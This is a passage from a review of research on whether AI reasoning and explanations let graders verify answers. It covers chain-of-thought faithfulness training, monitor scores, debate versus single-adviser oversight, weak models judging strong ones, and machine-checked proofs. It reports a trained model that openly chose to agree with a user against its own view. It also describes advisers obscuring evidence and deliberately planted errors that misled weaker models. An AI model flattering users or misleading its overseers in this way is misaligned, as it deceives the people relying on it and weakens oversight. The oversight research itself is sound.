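*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a prediction test like that of Mayne and colleagues. The method rewards reasoning that lets a second model predict the first one's answer to an altered question, which polish alone can't do. In one case, a user asked whether eating a husband's donut was wrong and suggested that it wasn't. After training, the model reasoned that most people would call it wrong, stated that it would go along with the user, and answered that it wasn't wrong. The answer was still sycophantic, but a reader could now see why. On tests with planted hints of this kind, training raised a monitor's score by about 35 points out of 100. It added only about 2 points of accuracy on more varied questions, and did little for hints that argued against an option. Training made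 the explanations more faithful, but it slightly lowered the models' own accuracy, usually by 1 or 2 points.

### Larger models and harder subjects

Most of this evidence comes from small models or easy subjects. Wen and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters, as did Kim and Lee. Both prover-verifier experiments used school mathematics. Hase and Potts trained models with up to 235 billion parameters, but on questions with two answer options.

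In a more ambitious example, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model on a verifier's grades for whole proofs and added a second check on whether the faults the verifier reported were real. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics, so training on grades for reasoning can work on hard problems. But a short explanation of a medical or legal answer, unlike a proof, does not give the verifier every step to check.

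Evidence from commercial models is limited, partly because some developers try to avoid this kind of training. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It found no clear decline in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but it expects that enough of this training would cause a decline, and it still aims to avoid such grading.

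No one has yet shown that a model trained to write checkable solutions in a subject with an answer key will also write them in a subject without one. Kirchner and colleagues hope it might, especially after training on many subjects, but they used only one dataset. It is also unclear how weak a grader can be. In their experiments, a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but with a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into repetitive nonsense. Better settings might have fixed this, but the researchers also suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check the prover's work.

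## Which tasks let a grader check an explanation

Some tasks produce explanations that even a strong verifier can't check. A person can check a route drawn through a maze by tracing it to the exit, but can only consider whether the reasons given for a sales forecast sound convincing. Five features of a task account for much of this difference.

### Five features that help a grader

A task is easier to check when a grader can judge each step separately, as in arithmetic. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) points out that the equations in a model's reasoning already supply many checkable claims, which a program can test with little computation while the model is still writing. The program may still reject a step that is right in context, such as n² = n, which is false for most numbers but true in a problem where n is 0 or 1. A grader can't judge the steps separately when the task is to decide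 whether a film review is favourable, because every phrase that an explanation quotes may be positive even though the review as a whole is not.

Checking should also take less work than solving. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare two maze problems. If the question is whether a maze has a way out, a marked route settles it. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a marked route to one exit reveals nothing about the other two. Suppose that solving a problem takes time s, checking an explanation takes time c, a share a of answers are right, and the check never fails. A person who checks every answer and solves the problem again when the answer is wrong spends an average of:

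time per question = c + (1 − a)s

If a grader has to solve the task whenever the model's answer is wrong, checking the explanation first saves time on average only if it takes less than the solving time multiplied by the probability that the model is right. If solving takes 20 minutes and the model is right 75% of the time, checking has to take less than 15 minutes. If the model is right 10% of the time, checking has to take less than 2 minutes.

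The grader also needs the relevant knowledge or the source text. Anyone can use a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia to confirm where Einstein was born. But a reader who doesn't know how a chemical reacts can't confirm a graduate-level chemistry answer from an explanation that only states the reaction.

A wrong answer is easier to catch when its explanation contains an error the grader can check. A wrong answer about a passage often needs an invented fact to support it, and a reader can look for that fact in the passage. But when the task is to predict whether a student will pass a class, as in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, every fact in the explanation may be true even though the prediction is wrong.

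Finally, an explanation is easier to check when it depends little on unstated facts. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) uses puzzles that state everything a reader needs, such as who is a student and who hangs out with whom. It also uses descriptions of scenes. In one, a woman in a wheelchair follows a toddler, and the model has to decide whether the description implies that she is his grandmother. The explanation is that she may not be, and a reader needs common sense to judge it.

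### Explanations as a means of verification

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose that the AI is right with probability a, the person is right with probability h, and the explanation lets the person recognise every right answer. The person accepts those answers and solves the other problems alone:

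accuracy together = a + (1 − a)h

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%, because both can verify its answers. If they couldn't, they would do best to ignore it.

Research on groups has produced a similar finding. A member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others if four conditions hold: the group shares a language or mathematical system, it has enough information, the members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a solution, and the member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show them.

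Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations allowed verification.

| | Explanation allowed verification | Explanation did not |
|---|---|---|
| Together, person and AI beat both alone | 5 | 0 |
| They did, but also without the explanation | 0 | 3 |
| They did not | 0 | 21 |

In most of the 21 failures, the explanations showed which features had influenced a prediction, such as a defendant's age in a forecast of reoffending. Such explanations may describe the AI's process accurately, but they don't show whether the prediction is right.

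The pattern may be less clear than it looks. Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and two studies of questions about long documents fell into different categories. In one of the five successes, the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, as Recchia and colleagues later suggested.

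The table also says that explanations of law-school admission questions don't let readers verify the answer. Yet in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a model's explanations of such questions helped students do better than the model itself. Fok and Weld can reply that verifiability is a matter of degree, and depends on the reader and the explanation as well as the task. But if researchers can tell whether an explanation allowed verification only by seeing whether it helped, no result could disprove the theory. Testing it requires an independent measure of verifiability, such as how long readers take to check an answer.

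Complementary performance is also a demanding standard for oversight, because a grader who falls short of it can still flag doubtful answers for an expert to check.

Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification often works in only one direction. In a maze, a marked route that runs through a wall doesn't show that there is no exit, so the reader has to start again. They also expect that people could find the nearest of three exits if the explanation marked the shortest route to each. Readers could then compare the routes, but they would have to trust that each one was the shortest.

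### Checking an explanation against a passage

Ye and Durrett's experiments give early evidence that an explanation's quality can predict whether an answer is right. They had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, answer questions about short texts and explain its answers. They recorded whether each explanation matched the text and whether it supported the answer. Some questions required combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs while ignoring two misleading ones. In one case, the model's explanation said that a manga series had 64 chapters, a number it took from a misleading paragraph. The right number was 24.

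The table uses figures calculated from the published percentages, with 250 questions in each set.

| Questions and check | Right answers that passed | Wrong answers that passed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: explanation supports the answer | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Wikipedia: explanation matches the text | 98% | 49% | 2.0 |
| Puzzles, explanation written first: matches the text | 84% | 58% | 1.4 |
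| Puzzles, answer written first: matches the text | 88% | 8% | 11 |

Most of the Wikipedia explanations for wrong answers supported those answers, so a grader who checked only for that support would have learned little. Comparing the explanations with the text was more useful, especially when they didn't match, since 48 of the 51 mismatched explanations came with a wrong answer.

On the puzzles, explanations written after the answer were a much better guide to whether the answer was correct than explanations written before it. When the model answered first, 95% of its explanations supported the answer, so an explanation for a wrong answer usually contained a made-up fact. When the model explained first, only 65% of its explanations supported the answer. It could copy two true sentences from the puzzle and then give an answer that didn't follow from them. A grader therefore needs to check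 both that the explanation matches the text and that the answer follows from it.

Ye and Durrett also automated the comparison for the puzzles. A program chose the first of the model's five most likely answers whose explanation matched the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. For the scene descriptions, where the explanations relied on common sense, they could only measure how many words the explanation shared with the description. Adding this measure to the model's probabilities raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.5%.

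Elbakian and Carton had two much stronger models, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, quote evidence from a document before answering. They compared the quotes with passages that people had marked as evidence, using an F1 score that is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

| Task for GPT-4 | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does a research abstract support a claim? | 0.76 | 0.11 |
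| Is a Wikipedia comment a personal attack? | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Which treatment worked better in a trial? | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Is an answer about a short text correct? | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Does a medical review support a health claim? | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Gemini's scores had equally large gaps on the first two tasks and almost none on the other three. On those three, its average F1 is higher than it should be given its published precision and recall, so the figures for those tasks are hard to interpret.

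The scoring probably creates part of the large gaps. People marked no evidence in comments that were not attacks, so if GPT-4 wrongly calls such a comment an attack and quotes some of it, the quote can't match anything. The scores fit this explanation. When GPT-4 was wrong on this task, it missed little of the marked evidence (recall of 0.92), but most of what it quoted was unmarked (precision of 0.18). A person might still find such a quote useful, because they could see that it wasn't an attack.

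For the health claims, a poor match with the marked evidence doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-4 missed much of the marked evidence, it could answer correctly both with that evidence highlighted and with it removed. Other parts of the document may have supported the same answer, or GPT-4 may have been able to answer without the document.

Long documents also made quoting less reliable. GPT-4 produced no genuine quotes for 40% of the questions about treatments. A program can catch invented quotes by searching the document, but a person still has to judge whether a genuine quote supports the answer. Elbakian and Carton did not test how well people do this.

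### One adviser or two

A grader who can't read the source text may still learn from two advisers who have read it, if each tries to expose the other's mistakes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with difficult questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story defended different answers, one of which was correct. In the alternative, called consultancy, a single adviser defended an answer that was correct half the time. Advisers could quote short extracts, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine.

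Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy with a single adviser, although the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so differences in how much practice participants had could have affected the comparison.

The causes of the judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. With a single adviser (consultancy), 52% of mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In debates, 46% happened because the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled advisers and debaters would make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. They found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the advisers and debaters, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing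 or deceiving.

Khan and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that better AI debaters did help judges answer questions about the same kind of stories. After AI debates, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had no arguments to read. They made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made judges more accurate, presumably because arguments for the truth improved too.

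*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, with AI judges. On every task, judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned a random side. But debate clearly improved on judges answering without advice only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results on the other tasks were mixed, so access to quotable evidence seems to account for much of debate's advantage.

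Comparing debate with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it is, because that adviser is wrong half the time. Real models are usually right more often, and an overseer can simply accept their answers. In Recchia and colleagues' more recent experiment, people who saw a model's arguments for both options did no better than the model alone.

### The same reasoning in four formats

An explanation's format can change how easily people check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 university students solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, each student in one format. The three interactive formats kept a summary of the problem's key quantities on the screen and gave each quantity its own colour.

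| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of connected quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The interactive formats might have raised the scores just by making students more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because guessing can't explain its rise from 66% to 85%. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a suspicious student who guessed which step was wrong would be right at most a quarter of the time.

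The paper reports exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, located steps and time, which must be a mistake for at least two of them. But separate comparisons found that each interactive format beat plain text on verdicts and located steps. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

These results seem to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that rewriting justifications in a clearer style did not help AI graders. But Zhu's team changed only the wording, while the interactive formats put the problem's quantities next to the steps that used them, which could help a person notice a correct calculation that uses the wrong number. Zhou and colleagues planted an error at a known step in each wrong solution, and the model that prepared the displays received labels marking those steps. A model converting a real explanation into a graph would not know where the mistake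 was, and might correct it or leave it out.

### What weaker models can do with stronger models' reasoning

If strong models' reasoning were clear enough, weaker and cheaper models could help check it. Roytburg and colleagues measured how useful models' reasoning was to weaker models by giving small models part of a solution and asking them to finish it. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a moderate correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness.

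They then asked small models to judge whether whole solutions were right, including some with planted errors. The results differed by subject:

- On competition mathematics, when a model's reasoning was more useful, the small graders' objections were more often justified (a correlation of 0.90), and they caught more of the errors (0.62).
- On law-school logic questions, their objections were again more often justified (0.82), but they did not catch more errors.
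- On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers took the length of the reasoning into account.

These results fit the idea that graders need relevant knowledge as well as clear steps. A small model can recalculate a sum but can't rederive a fact about biochemistry. The correlations compare only about a dozen models, though, and don't show that making a model's reasoning more useful would make its errors easier to find. Planted errors may also be unusually easy to catch. For GPT-OSS-120B, a score that combines both kinds of success fell from 0.83 on planted errors to 0.47 on natural ones.

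Reasoning can mislead a weaker model as well as help it. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, passed reasoning from four models to seven others. Correct reasoning fixed between 64% and 74% of the receiving models' mistakes, depending on the subject. When the sending model deliberately added an error, the reasoning overturned between 28% and 49% of the right answers the receiving models had given on their own.

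The damage was greatest in grade-school arithmetic, where errors should be easiest to check. Checkable steps protect a grader only if it checks them, and the receiving models had little reason to, because they were prompted to answer "using the logic provided". They had also answered most of the science and common-sense questions correctly without help, which may have made them harder to mislead on those questions.

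Larger receiving models were not reliably better at keeping their right answers. Llama 3.1 70B gave up right answers more often than the much smaller Phi-4 in all four subjects. Asking several models doesn't remove the danger either. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) warns that they may all agree on a wrong answer after reading the same reasoning.

### Machine-checked proofs and research proposals

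A program can do some of the checking if a model first translates the explanation into formal language. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a step's premises and conclusion into formulas, and a program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows. The solver is reliable, but the language model may mistranslate a faulty sentence into a valid formula, which the solver will then accept.

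A complete proof in Lean avoids this problem because the formal text is itself the proof. The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 had 17 million lines, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping, yet Lean's community certified it the day after its release. Five days after the release, a 76,000-line version appeared, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same pace. The shorter version may be easier to learn from, but it did not make the proof more certain.

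Research proposals are among the hardest tasks for a grader to check. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. That is only about nine more pairs than guessing would get right on average. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often.

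In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results give no sign that models have improved at judging research, even though they became much better at mathematics over the same period. The test had too few pairs to show that newer models are worse.

A research proposal has almost none of the features that make an explanation checkable. Every sentence in a bad proposal may be true, and a proposal's success may depend on facts that nobody has written down or discovered yet, such as whether a method that works on small models will work on large ones. The surest way to find out is to do the research, which takes far more work than reading the proposal.
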